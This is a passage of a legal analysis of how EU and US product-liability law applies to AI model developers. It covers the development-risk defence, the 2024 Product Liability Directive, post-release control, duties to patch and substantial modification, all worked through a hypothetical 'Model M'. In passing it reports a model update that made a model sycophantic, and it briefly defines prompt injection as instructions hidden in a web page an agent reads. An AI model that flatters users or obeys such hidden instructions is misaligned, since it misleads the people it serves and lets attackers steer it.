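The leading judgment is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British legislation had based the defence on what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The European Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could point to the usual precautions in its industry. The Court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not name a British judgment that had misapplied the law. But it set a demanding test for the defence, based on the most advanced knowledge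 in any field, regardless of industry practice or what the particular producer knew. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time, and the Court left national judges to decide what "accessible" means.

The defence depends on whether a defect could have been discovered, not whether it could have been fixed. In *A and Others v National Blood Authority and Another* (2001), an English court held a blood supplier liable to patients infected with hepatitis C through transfusions. The supplier knew that some blood carried the virus but had no way to tell which. The judge found that the defence did not cover this known risk, even if the supplier could have done nothing about it. An AI developer that knows its model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, but cannot predict which questions will trigger it, would be in much the same position.

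Article 11(1)(e) of the European Union's 2024 Directive keeps the defence but adds a second period. The manufacturer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product first reached the market or entered service, "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. A developer controls a hosted model long after release, so the interpretation of "or" matters a great deal.

On a release-date reading, the maker may choose which date's knowledge counts, so it escapes liability if it proves that the defect was undiscoverable on the day of release, whatever researchers learned afterwards. This is the more natural meaning of "or" in a list of things a defendant may prove. The drafters also knew how to tie a later date to control, since the article on defectiveness applies the later date "where the manufacturer retains control".

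On a whole-period reading, the maker must prove that the defect was undiscoverable throughout the time the maker had control. Recital 52 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) supports this reading because it mentions only the period of control, not the day of release. A recital cannot override an article, but it can help interpret an ambiguous one.

The whole-period reading also makes better sense of the article. If makers could freely choose either date, they would never need the longer period, because a defect that nobody could discover at any time during the maker's control was also undiscoverable on the day of release. The "or" is easier to explain if the release date is meant for products that leave the maker's control on that day and the longer period for the rest. Updates cause a worse problem for the release-date reading. If a product is released in January and an update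 introduces a defect in March, nobody could have discovered the defect in January because it did not exist. The maker could then escape liability for the kind of defect that the Directive elsewhere makes it liable for.

The whole-period reading is harsh in that it gives the maker no time to react, so a discovery on Monday would defeat the defence for an injury on Tuesday. On a literal reading, the period would continue after the injury if the developer kept the model running, and the defence would then come close to Keeton's hindsight. A court would presumably end the period at the injury, since later knowledge could not have prevented it.

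Article 11(2) removes a defence if the defect results from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. It applies only to the defence in Article 11(1)(c), which covers defects that probably did not exist at release. The developer of a hosted model therefore cannot plead that an update introduced the defect, but can still try to prove that nobody could have discovered it. Some lawyers believe that software makers have lost this second defence too. Product Law Perspective, a legal blog, tells companies that they cannot use it in the cases listed in Article 11(2).

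Member states can take the defence away. Under Article 18, a state can keep an existing rule that holds makers liable for undiscoverable defects if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can also introduce a new rule of this kind for specific categories of products if the rule is proportionate and serves the public interest, but it must then wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could use this procedure to deny the defence to developers of medical chatbots, for example, and a developer's liability for the same version would then differ between countries.

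### Test results that stay inside the company

Developers test their models before release and do not publish everything they find. In the United States, unpublished results count against the developer under either view, because the foresight rule covers what the developer actually knew as well as what an expert could have found out. Much of the evidence that hurt Lederle in *Feldman* came from its own letters. One of its managers later wrote that the company had "unquestionably demonstrated" the link between tetracycline and tooth staining by November 1962.

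The EU position is less obvious, because the test is objective and the knowledge must be accessible. In the case the Court of Justice decided in 1997, its adviser, the Advocate General, contrasted a study in an international English-language journal with one by a researcher in Manchuria, published in a local Chinese journal that never leaves the region. According to an account on Mondaq, the judge in the hepatitis case took the Manchurian example to mean unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory, and such research would not be accessible.

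A developer should not be able to use this rule to exclude its own secret findings. It might argue that a hazard recorded only in its internal files was not part of the accessible state of knowledge, and that EU law disregards what a particular maker actually knew. But the Court of Justice disregarded actual knowledge so that an ignorant maker could not plead its ignorance, and nothing in its reasoning protects a maker that knew. The research was also accessible to the company that did it. Above all, the developer has to prove that the defect could not be discovered, and its own report would show that somebody had discovered it.

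The defence is stronger when a rival's results were secret, since the developer could not have read them. The claimant may still be able to use them as evidence of what was discoverable. If the rival found the same hazard in its own model with a published testing method, the developer could have used that method too. If the rival invented the method and kept it secret, the finding proves little about what others could have done.

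The claimant must first learn that the test results exist. Under Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, while protecting trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that tests little has less to disclose, but this does not help it much because it must still prove that tests available at the time would not have revealed the defect.

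### When one version reveals a hazard in another

*Feldman* is also relevant because Declomycin belonged to a family of similar drugs, the tetracyclines. From 1956, researchers had reported that tetracyclines accumulate in the growing bones and teeth of animals. In 1959 one of these researchers found dark stains on the teeth of 40 out of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Lederle's expert answered that those patients were unusual and that Declomycin had only just come on the market. In 1963 the regulator at first left Declomycin out of the new warning because specific clinical evidence was lacking. The New Jersey Supreme Court nevertheless found "overwhelming" evidence that by November 1962 Lederle knew enough to warn doctors about Declomycin as well.

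A finding about one version of a model can give its developer knowledge about another. How much it reveals depends on the cause of the hazard. If pre-training caused it, every version in the lineage probably has it until further training removes it. If it comes from one version's agent functions, the finding is not evidence about versions without them. A drug developer may need years of clinical studies to find out whether a related drug has the same side effect, but a model developer that still has the older weights can run the same test on them the same afternoon, and would find it hard to argue that it could not have obtained the answer.

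If the developer first finds the hazard in December while testing C, a court that fixes the knowledge date at B's release in September cannot count the discovery as knowledge the developer had then. The claimant can still use it to show what a test in September would have found. A court that applies hindsight, or the whole-period reading of the EU defence, can count the discovery directly.

### The two injuries under each rule

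Nearly every rule gives the same answer for the user of version C, who was injured on 20 January 2027, because the hazard had been public for 87 days when the developer released C. The rules give different answers for the user of version B.

| Rule | User of version B | User of version C |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, as in the Hawaii asbestos cases | The court assumes that the developer knew | The court assumes that the developer knew |
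| New Jersey, warning claim | The developer must prove that the hazard was not knowable on 1 September | The hazard was already public |
| California, warning claim | The user must prove that the hazard was known or knowable on 1 September | The hazard was already public |
| Florida, design claim | Jurors consider knowledge at manufacture, no later than 1 September | The hazard was already public, if manufacture ended after 15 October |
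| EU development-risk defence | Under the 1985 directive, the developer must prove that the hazard was undiscoverable on 1 September | Under the 2024 Directive, the defence fails on either reading |

The entry for Florida depends on what it means to manufacture a model. The developer of C could argue that the hazard came from pre-training, which ended before 1 March 2026, and that jurors should consider what was known then. The user would answer that the product she received was C, with its agent functions, and that the developer finished making it only shortly before 10 January. Her argument better fits how courts treat other products. When a carmaker puts an old engine into a new car, courts do not usually judge the whole car by the year of the engine.

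Researchers published the hazard on 15 October, which makes the case of B's user look weaker than it is. The researchers must have found the hazard before they published it, and a hazard can be discoverable long before anyone discovers it. By 1 September the developer had used the model internally for six months, and the public had been able to test version A for three months. If the researchers used a well-known testing method on A, they could have found the hazard in the summer, and so could the developer. The developer would then probably lose in New Jersey and under the 1985 directive, where it has the burden of proof, and the user would have a good argument in California. If the discovery required a method invented in October, the developer should win under all three rules.

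Judging the developer with hindsight would spare the user of B this dispute, but he might have to argue over whether a fix was possible. His design claim could still fail if nobody could have built a working filter before December. He would do better to claim that the developer should have given a warning, which would have needed no new technology, but he would have to show that he would have acted on it.

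The ambiguity in the 2024 Directive affects neither user, because the 1985 directive probably governs B and the hazard was public before C existed. The outcome would depend on how the 2024 Directive is read if the developer had released B on 10 December 2026 and the hazard had become discoverable only on 5 January 2027. The developer would then owe the injured user nothing under the Directive on the release-date reading, but on the whole-period reading it would have lost the defence 15 days before the injury.

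## The developer's continuing control after release

The developer of Model M could have changed, restricted or switched off version B on the morning of the injury, whereas a ladder maker can do nothing about a ladder after selling it. Under the 1985 directive, this control did not affect the defect date, which was the day the maker put the product into circulation. Under the 2024 Directive, it can affect that date. Gerhard Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, describes the principle behind the change as "liability follows control".

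### How control moves the defect date

Article 4(5) of the European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive describes two kinds of control. A maker has control if it supplies a component or an update, modifies the product, or consents to someone else doing either. It also has control if it can supply updates, directly or through another company. The definition doesn't join the two with "and" or "or", but recital 19 treats the ability to supply updates as enough. A developer therefore still controls a released version that it could update, even if it never does.

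Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another firm's product merely by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. In an example from recital 50, a company presents a smart television as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another firm's website. The television maker is liable for defects in the app.

Under Article 7(2)(e), a court deciding whether a product is defective considers the moment of release or, if the maker kept control after that, the moment the product left its control. This is one of nine listed circumstances that the court weighs together, so the date is less of a strict cut-off than in American law. Under Recital 32, courts should "also" take the end of control into account, which suggests that the release date stays relevant.

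A hosted model may still be under the developer's control when it injures someone, and the article does not cover that situation. The sensible date to use is the day of the injury, and a court would presumably also end the period for the development-risk defence on that day.

Wagner argues that the Directive only moves forward the date as of which courts judge a product, and that they must still judge it from the maker's position on that date, without hindsight. A court that judges version B as of 20 January 2027 should ask what safety people could expect of a hosted model in January and ignore a better filter invented in March.

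### The defence that software makers lose

The defence in Article 11(1)(c), for defects that probably did not exist at release, is meant for the ladder that rusts in a damp garage. Article 11(2) takes it away if the defect is due to one of four things within the maker's control:

- a related service, meaning a digital service that the product needs for one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system
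- software, including updates
- a lack of updates "necessary to maintain safety"
- a substantial modification

In a car, this list distinguishes faulty braking software from worn brake pads. An AI model consists entirely of software, so the second item covers almost any defect it could have. Under recital 32, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer cannot avoid liability by blaming a system's capacity to learn.

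The defence only covers defects that arose after September, so it fails if version B's weights were already defective then. The developer might reply that the second item concerns software that makes a product worse after release, whereas B's weights have not changed since September. To use the defence, the developer would also have to argue that B was safe enough by the expectations of September and became defective in October, when the hazard became public and people could expect protection from it. The defect would then be the missing protection, and the third item on the list would apply.

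### Is there a duty to patch?

Recital 51 confirms that makers are liable when a product causes harm because they did not supply a necessary security update. Yet its last sentence states that the Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide updates". Wagner calls it a mystery why legislators added this sentence. He argues that, despite it, a maker liable for harm from a missing update has "an implied duty to provide updates". He accepts that consumers cannot use the Directive to demand an update before harm occurs, and need a claim under their contract to do so.

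Practitioners have read the provision in much the same way. The law firm Freshfields says it "might effectively create an obligation to update products". The International Bar Association article *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* states more firmly that makers must keep their software safe through updates if they can.

This reading faces two good objections. The first is that Article 11(2)(c) only removes a defence. The injured person must still prove that the product was defective, and pointing to a better version is not enough. The second comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products. According to the European Union's *Recital 31* to that Act, a missing security update can lead to product liability, but the obligation to supply such updates belongs in the Act. Article 13 also requires manufacturers to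 record the vulnerabilities they learn about and to update their risk assessments where necessary (European Union, 2024). Legislators thus put the duty to supply updates in a different law from the one that compensates people harmed by their absence. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) also links Article 11(2)(c) to the duties in the Act.

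Wagner's reading correctly describes the financial pressure on makers, but the distinction between a duty and a liability affects how the developer of a hosted model can respond. A developer with a duty to update version B would have to repair it, while one that is only liable for the harm B causes can switch it off instead, which may be cheaper and safer.

It is also unclear which updates are "necessary to maintain safety". Recital 51 mentions cybersecurity repeatedly. If the phrase covers only cybersecurity, a developer would have to protect an AI agent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The developer would not have to correct a model that recommends dangerous drug doses, since no attacker is involved.

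The broader reading is more convincing. Article 11(2)(c) does not mention cybersecurity, and a recital cannot narrow an article. The legislators named cybersecurity where they meant it, as in Article 7(2)(f), which treats cybersecurity requirements as one kind of safety requirement. Recital 51 itself refers to the EU's rules on medical devices, and these devices can injure patients without being hacked.

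Even on the broader reading, the word "necessary" sets a limit. If version C makes slightly fewer medical errors than version B, that alone does not make B defective. Freshfields's suggestion that makers may have to keep products up to "the latest safety standards" therefore goes too far. For a hosted model, the dispute over the phrase matters less than it seems, because a defect in the model is usually due to software, and Article 11(2) already removes the defence on that ground.

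### American duties after the sale

American courts start from the date of sale and add a few duties afterwards. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller must warn people after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. It can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they do not know of the risk.
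3. A warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The law firm Reed Smith (1998) noted that this duty applies even if no one knew of the risk at the time of sale. States have not adopted it uniformly. Meredith, Celentano and colleagues write in *Understanding and Defending New Technologies*, a paper for lawyers who defend manufacturers, that most jurisdictions do not require a maker to tell past buyers about a new safety device if the product was not defective when sold.

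The developer of a chatbot can meet these conditions far more easily than a toaster maker can, because it can show every user a notice when they next log in. It has more difficulty warning people who use a business customer's app, because it often doesn't know who they are and may have to rely on the customer to pass the warning on.

The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable only if it carelessly carries out a recall that the government ordered or that the seller began voluntarily. Bexis (2024), a blogger on the defence side of drug and device litigation, insists that the common law never requires a recall without a government order. Courts are almost as reluctant to make manufacturers retrofit old products. In *Ostendorf v. Clark Equipment Co.* (2003), the Kentucky Supreme Court followed the majority rule that a maker need not retrofit a product that was not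 defective when sold. As Meredith and colleagues report, the court relied on a comment in the Restatement that a duty to keep updating products would unreasonably burden makers and discourage new designs. The Restatement also justifies the limits on recall duties on the ground that government agencies are better than courts at gathering the data needed to decide on a recall.

Awkwardly, a company can be liable under these rules for handling a voluntary recall badly, but may not be liable if it does nothing.

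Bloomberg Law's *Over the air recalls carry legal risks for auto manufacturers* describes car recalls in which the manufacturer repairs the software remotely and the owner may not hear of the recall until well after the repair. Much of the argument about burden assumes that the maker must find the owners, persuade them to bring the product in and pay a mechanic, but these recalls require none of that. Peck, writing in the Hastings Law Journal, argues that remote updates call for new standards of accountability. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI-driven machines, asks policymakers to decide when makers should answer for harm after they release a new model but fail to offer older machines a safety-relevant update.

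Courts could recognise a duty in such cases without abandoning their precedents. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to impose a duty to recall or repair in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), but it made an exception for "some controlling relationship" between the maker and the product. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has about as much control over it as a maker can have.

A duty to patch faces serious objections. Developing a patch may require weeks of training and testing, even though distributing it takes little effort. A patch can also do harm, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did by making its model sycophantic. Business customers often choose a pinned version because they have tested it, and a hospital whose model changes overnight can no longer rely on its tests. Finally, if the duty depends on being able to update a product, makers have a reason to give up that ability.

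These objections are strong against a duty to retrain old weights but weak against a duty to take reasonable care of a model the developer still runs. Reasonable care could mean adding a filter or a warning, restricting one dangerous function, or shutting the model down. A negligence claim for leaving version B in use would also avoid the recall cases, because it concerns the developer's daily running of the model rather than a failure to repair a product it had sold.

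In the United States, a clear warning to B's users in October would satisfy the duty under section 10, but under recital 31 of the European Union's Directive, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

### A hosted model

The Directive applies to a hosted model only if the model is a product rather than a service. The European Law Institute proposes deciding this by who mainly uses the software, much like distinguishing buying a car from taking a taxi. Someone who opens a companion chatbot decides when to use it and what to type, so the Institute would treat the chatbot as a product. The Institute calls this test tentative because the Court of Justice of the European Union has not yet ruled on the question.

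The developer controls a version until it switches that version off. Switching it off also prevents new harmful conversations, but it doesn't end liability for earlier ones, some of which cause harm only later. Suppose version A writes the control software for a home heating system in August 2026, the developer retires A in December, and the heating system starts a fire in 2028. Read literally, Article 7(2)(e) would put the defect date in December. August would make more sense, because later changes to A could not have altered software it had already written, although the developer might still have been able to warn the owner.

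Continuing control does not extend the final deadline for claims. Under Article 17, the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless the injured person has already sued. Only a substantial modification starts a new period. If a developer releases a version in January 2027 and never changes it, someone injured by it in February 2037 has no claim under the Directive, even if the developer still runs that version.

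Developers might hesitate to retire a version for safety reasons because doing so could look like an admission. A court may take the withdrawal into account, but under recital 34, withdrawal alone does not create a presumption that the product was defective.

### A model that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that posts its weights for anyone to use, modify and share would normally be exempt, while a company that sells licences to its weights would not.

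A company that gives weights away to attract customers for its paid services is harder to classify. Under Recital 14, posting open-source software in a public repository does not count as supplying it to the market unless this is done in the course of a commercial activity, but commercial supply can be free of charge. Wagner sees the exemption as a privilege for people who write open-source software in their leisure time, not for open-source software as such. On that view, a company with a business reason for giving its weights away would probably be liable.

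If the Directive applies, the point at which the developer's control ends is debatable. The developer cannot alter or delete a copy on somebody else's computer, but it can post corrected weights on the same download page, and under Article 4(5) the ability to supply updates is enough to count as control.

The better view is that a developer keeps control of a released model while it can actually produce and publish a fix. Once it has published one, it should not be liable merely because a user kept the old copy, but it remains liable if the weights were already defective at release. One could object that this gives every software company with a website control over everything it has ever released, and that control should require a direct channel to each copy, like automatic updates on a phone. But recital 51 includes the example of an owner who does not install a safety update, and it places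 that failure beyond the maker's control. The example would be unnecessary if products that owners have to update themselves were never within the maker's control.

Retiring a downloadable version changes much less than retiring a hosted one. Removing the weights from the website prevents new downloads from that site but leaves existing copies running, and the developer keeps control if it could still supply a fix. If the developer tried to end its control by dismissing the team that maintains the model, a court could ask how long users were entitled to expect support, since recital 30 lists a product's expected lifespan among the factors that shape safety expectations.

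### An old version kept for business customers

A developer that keeps version B running for business customers controls it as fully as its newest model. But those customers have chosen to stay with B, and the developer will want them to share the blame.

The developer of a hosted model can act on a hazard in version B without the customer installing anything. It can place a filter around B without altering the weights, and so without breaking a promise that a pinned version's weights will never change. If no filter works, it can stop offering B. The developer would therefore gain little by comparing a customer that refuses to move to version C with an owner who ignores an update, even if C were safe. In fact, C has the same hazard as B, so moving would not have helped. The developer could also cite a recital to the Cyber Resilience Act, in which the European Union (2024) accepts that makers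 may supply minor security updates only for the latest version of their software. That argument is weak too, because the recital concerns the duty to supply updates, not compensation for injuries.

Contract terms offer the developer little protection either. Under Article 15, a term labelling B a legacy version that customers use at their own risk has no effect against the injured person. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm, such as the business customer's, also does not reduce the developer's liability.

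The developer controls B until it shuts B down for the last customer, even if it has already announced the shutdown or stopped accepting new customers. Suppose it announces in December that B will close in March. It still controls B in January, and if it is closing B for safety reasons, an injured user will ask why customers needed three more months. If the developer instead gives a customer the weights to run on the customer's own servers, B becomes much like a downloaded model, and the developer's control depends on whether it can still supply updates.

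### Version B's user under the new Directive

The 1985 Directive probably governs the claim by B's user. If the 2024 Directive applied instead, the court could judge B by the safety that people were entitled to expect on 20 January 2027, because the developer was still running B on that day.

The user would not win simply because the hazard was public. A developer needs some time to check a report and build a protection, so an injury on 16 October would have been a difficult case. By 20 January, 97 days after the publication, the developer would need a good explanation for not having filtered the dangerous requests, restricted B or withdrawn it. It might answer that no filter worked and that B was too useful to withdraw. Wagner would let a court weigh such drawbacks and benefits, but the European Law Institute expects this to remain disputed until the Court of Justice decides it. If the hazard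 can cause serious injury, the developer would probably lose whether or not the court weighed them.

The developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after release, since Article 11(2) removes that defence. The business customer's decision to keep B would not reduce the user's compensation. If the customer had built B into its own app, the user might be able to claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

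The user of B should therefore win under the 2024 Directive unless the developer proves that nobody could have discovered the hazard on 1 September and the court accepts the release-date reading of the development-risk defence.

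## When a developer's own update makes a new product

A developer that runs a hosted model is already liable for defects that its own updates introduce. Whether an update also creates a new product matters mainly because the product's release date determines which EU directive governs a claim and when the ten-year limit on claims starts. Under the 2024 Directive, an update that is a "substantial modification" can change both.

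### Three conditions

Article 4(18) of the European Union's Directive first refers courts to product safety law. If EU or national safety rules define a substantial change for the product in question, that definition applies. If they set no threshold, a change after release is substantial when it meets three conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type.
2. The manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee that change.
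3. It alters the kind of hazard, adds a new hazard or raises the level of risk.

The article requires all three. Recital 39 is looser, because it treats a change as substantial if it alters the product's intended functions, affects its compliance with safety requirements or changes its risk profile. Under that wording, a new risk profile would be enough even if the developer had foreseen the change. A court should follow the article, because a recital cannot change it. California's SB 53 uses a similar phrase, "substantially modified version", and the European Commission has its own rule on which versions form a single model, but neither governs compensation.

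Purpose and type are fairly easy to apply. A chatbot that gains the ability to send emails and make payments has a new purpose, and is arguably a new type of product. Performance is harder, because almost every round of training makes a model slightly better or worse at something. The amount of training doesn't show how much a model has changed, either. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) points out that some techniques substantially alter a model's behaviour with negligible computation. One is activation steering, which shifts the network's internal signals while it runs. A court could read "performance" broadly without much harm, because an update that only makes the model better at algebra would not meet the hazard condition.

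The Directive neither defines the initial risk assessment nor requires a developer to write one. If a developer never wrote one, every later change would presumably meet the second condition, because none was foreseen in an assessment. Writing "we will update the model often" would help little, because the particular change in performance, purpose or type must have been foreseen in the assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that providers face "a strategic choice" under a similar rule in the AI Act, because they decide how broadly to define what they assess at the start. A long list of planned functions would help the developer of Model M argue that its later versions are not new products. But the list would also be evidence against the developer, which would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered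 a danger it had listed.

A patch that only reduces a danger does not meet the hazard condition, so a developer does not restart the ten-year limit by making its model safer. An update that makes the model safer overall may still qualify if it introduces a new hazard, for example if it halves the number of medical errors but lets the model delete files. Under the article, "a new hazard" is enough, and nothing in the text allows a court to offset it against improvements elsewhere. The update itself must also cause the change. Version B was no more dangerous after researchers published Model M's hazard in October than it had been in September.

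### What a new product changes

Under recital 39 of the European Union's Directive, a substantially modified product counts as a new product once the developer supplies it again. Software may be modified without a second sale, so under recital 40 the new product dates from when the modification "is actually made". If a developer makes such a modification by replacing the weights on its servers, the new product dates from the day of the replacement, even for customers who subscribed years ago.

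Article 17 starts a new ten-year period for claims when an update substantially modifies a product. If a developer launches a chatbot in March 2027 and substantially modifies it in June 2031 by adding agent functions, the deadline for claims moves from March 2037 to June 2041. Under recital 58, smaller updates do not change the deadline. Recital 57 justifies having a deadline on the ground that products age and safety standards rise. Ageing fits a hosted model poorly, because weights do not wear out.

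The new period seems to cover old defects as well as new ones. If a hazard from the original pre-training remains in the modified chatbot, the Article 17 period still runs from the modification, because the article refers to the modified product as a whole. Someone else who modifies the model can escape liability for a part that the modification did not affect, but the original developer cannot use this defence.

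A substantial modification also affects the development-risk defence, because it gives the product a later release date. Even if the defence is read to depend on what was discoverable at release, the developer would have to show that the defect was undiscoverable on that later date. Smaller updates do not change the release date, so on that reading a developer could still escape liability for a defect that a smaller update introduced.

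Developers often stage releases, giving a new version to a small share of users first, which makes the date less certain. CERRE notes that under the AI Act it is unclear whether such a test counts as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The answer should be easier for compensation, because supply in the course of business counts under the Directive even if it is free. A user in the test group therefore probably receives the new product on the day the test reaches them.

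### The change of law on 9 December 2026

The 2024 Directive originally applied to products released "after 9 December 2026", and Article 21 kept the 1985 directive in force for products released before that date, so neither covered a product released on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May 2026 by changing Article 2(1) to "after 8 December 2026".

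Both provisions depend on when the developer first supplied the product, regardless of when the injury happens. Someone injured by version B in 2035 will still have to rely on the 1985 directive.

The newer law is considerably better for claimants. It expressly covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely. Under recital 48, the claimant need not explain how an AI system works internally. The 1985 directive has no such presumption, and its ten-year limit has no extension for injuries that are slow to appear.

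A more basic problem for the user of version B is that the 1985 directive may not cover software at all. It defines a product as any movable item, includes electricity and never mentions software. IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, writes that the new Directive ends long-standing discussions about whether product liability law covers software. But the new Directive applies only to products released from 9 December 2026, so the question remains open for earlier ones.

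Claimants can argue that software was already a product under the 1985 Directive, because recital 13 of the European Union's 2024 Directive uses the word "clarify" when it says that software is a product. The developer can answer that legislators thought it necessary to name electricity in 1985 but did not name software until 2024. The developer's argument is stronger for a hosted model than for a program sold on a disc, because the user of a hosted model never receives anything movable. If the developer is right, the user of B has no claim under either directive and must rely on national law, such as negligence or contract.

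The directive that governs version C depends on whether C is a separate product or an update to an existing one. The separate-product view fits the situation of business customers, who can choose B or C by its own ID. It is hard to call C a modification of B while B still runs unchanged alongside it.

The single-product view fits the experience of someone who opens the same app every day and one morning gets C instead of B. The structure of the Directive also supports it. Several provisions treat updates as changes to one product, and recital 35 refers to "a previous version of the product". If every new version were a separate product, the rules on substantial modification through software would almost never apply.

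| How a court treats Model M | User of version B | User of version C |
|---|---|---|
| Each version is a separate product | 1985 directive | 2024 Directive |
| One product, and the first risk assessment did not foresee agent functions | 1985 directive | 2024 Directive, if the court follows recital 39 |
| One product, and the first risk assessment foresaw agent functions | 1985 directive | 1985 directive |

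If M is one product and nobody foresaw the agent functions, C very probably meets all three conditions. A model that could previously only give a dangerous answer can now act on it. But the user of C still has to rely on recital 39. Article 2(1) covers products "placed on the market", meaning first supplied, after 8 December, and M was first supplied in June. The modified model has a first supply date in January only if it counts as a new product, and no article states that it does.

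The developer has a counter-argument based on Article 17, which has one rule for the date a product is first placed on the market and a separate rule for substantially modified products. The separate rule would be unnecessary if modification automatically counted as a new first supply. The user's reading is still better. Recitals 39, 40 and 58 all treat the modified product as new or "essentially" new, and on the developer's reading a company could keep a chatbot from 2026 under the old law indefinitely, however much the company changed it. No court has ruled on the question, because the Directive applies only from 9 December 2026.

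If the developer foresaw the agent functions, its initial risk assessment could keep C under the 1985 directive. The developer would then benefit from older, weaker rules because it had considered the danger, which would be an uncomfortable result. The user would do better to argue that C is a separate product, because the initial risk assessment would then be irrelevant.

### Changes planned and assessed in advance

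The AI Act also exempts a developer's planned changes to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment under Article 43(4). If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

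A new purpose is therefore enough under the AI Act, but the Directive's own test also requires a change in the hazard. For high-risk systems, the AI Act's definition probably applies to compensation as well, because Article 4(18) of the Directive applies product safety rules before its own test. For example, a developer who extends a diagnostic tool from adults to children could create a new product even if the tool is equally safe for both.

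This scheme fits ordinary chatbots badly because, as CERRE points out, general-purpose systems have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version with. A court would therefore have to apply the Directive's three conditions to these systems.

For now, the same is probably true of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national assessment bodies were behind schedule. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

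The amendment also clarifies that a provider that lawfully supplied at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep supplying units of the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays unchanged. This gives developers a reason not to change a design, even when they could improve it.

The Product Liability Directive has no comparable rule for further units. If the developer of Model M installs a new copy of version B on a customer's servers in January 2027, the claimant could argue that this copy is a product first supplied in January. The 2024 Directive would then govern it, even though the weights date from September. The argument is much weaker when B runs on the developer's servers, because customers do not receive copies.

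The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes to medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lets it make specified changes without a new submission for each. According to Ferrario and Hatherley, the plan describes the expected changes and sets out a protocol for making them safely, and the manufacturer monitors the device's performance in use. The plan concerns permission to market the device rather than compensation for injuries.

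The FDA's approach has an advantage over the Directive's test, because a regulator sees the plan before the manufacturer relies on it. A chatbot developer's initial risk assessment may be a document that nobody outside the company has read. However, prior review does not guarantee a good plan. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits that found that submissions to the FDA persistently lacked the technical detail needed to evaluate changes to a model.

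A developer can also plan a procedure without foreseeing its result. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) trained language models to detect false answers, with 59 runs for each of 36 combinations of model and amount of training data. The runs of a given combination differed only in their random seed, which determined such things as the choice and order of training examples. In one combination, about one run in five fell below the required performance, and several of those did little better than chance. Such a failure can be hard to notice, because when a detector flags nothing, it may be broken or there may be no false answers to flag.

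Suppose the developer of Model M plans to retrain its safety filter every month by the same method, and one run produces a filter that no longer works. The developer foresaw the retraining but not the failure. It should be able to call the result a planned change only if its plan set a minimum performance and the new filter met it. CERRE reads the AI Act similarly, as requiring a system that learns after release to stay within the limits of its original risk assessment.

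Even a planned change that improves one product can make another perform worse. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm about a patient. The first system's developer recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate. The unchanged alarm system now receives scores unlike those its developer validated it on, and may perform worse. Neither product has undergone a substantial modification, but patients face a new risk. Under the Directive, a court can still consider the foreseeable effects of one product on another when it decides whether either is defective.

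CERRE wants the European Commission's AI Office to make the AI Act's test more predictable. It proposes criteria such as new functions that increase risk, a catalogue of changes to the model, its prompts and its safeguards, and lists of examples that would and would not meet the test. Routine updates would generally stay outside the regime. These proposals would help developers, but lists are of limited use for language models because the same technical step can be trivial or dangerous. For example, two added sentences in a system prompt might correct the date format or unlock a new capability.

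### A long series of small updates

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations at launch, and each monthly update raises that rate by 5%. The first update adds half a dangerous answer per 100,000 conversations, an increase few tests would detect. After two years the rate is about 32, more than three times the launch rate.

If a court compares each version with the one before it, it may never find an update large enough to make a new product. If it compares the current version with the one at launch, the chatbot has become a much more dangerous product. Under the month-by-month comparison, a chatbot launched in November 2026 would stay under the 1985 directive permanently, and from November 2036 nobody could bring a new claim about it under either directive, even if none of the original weights were still in use.

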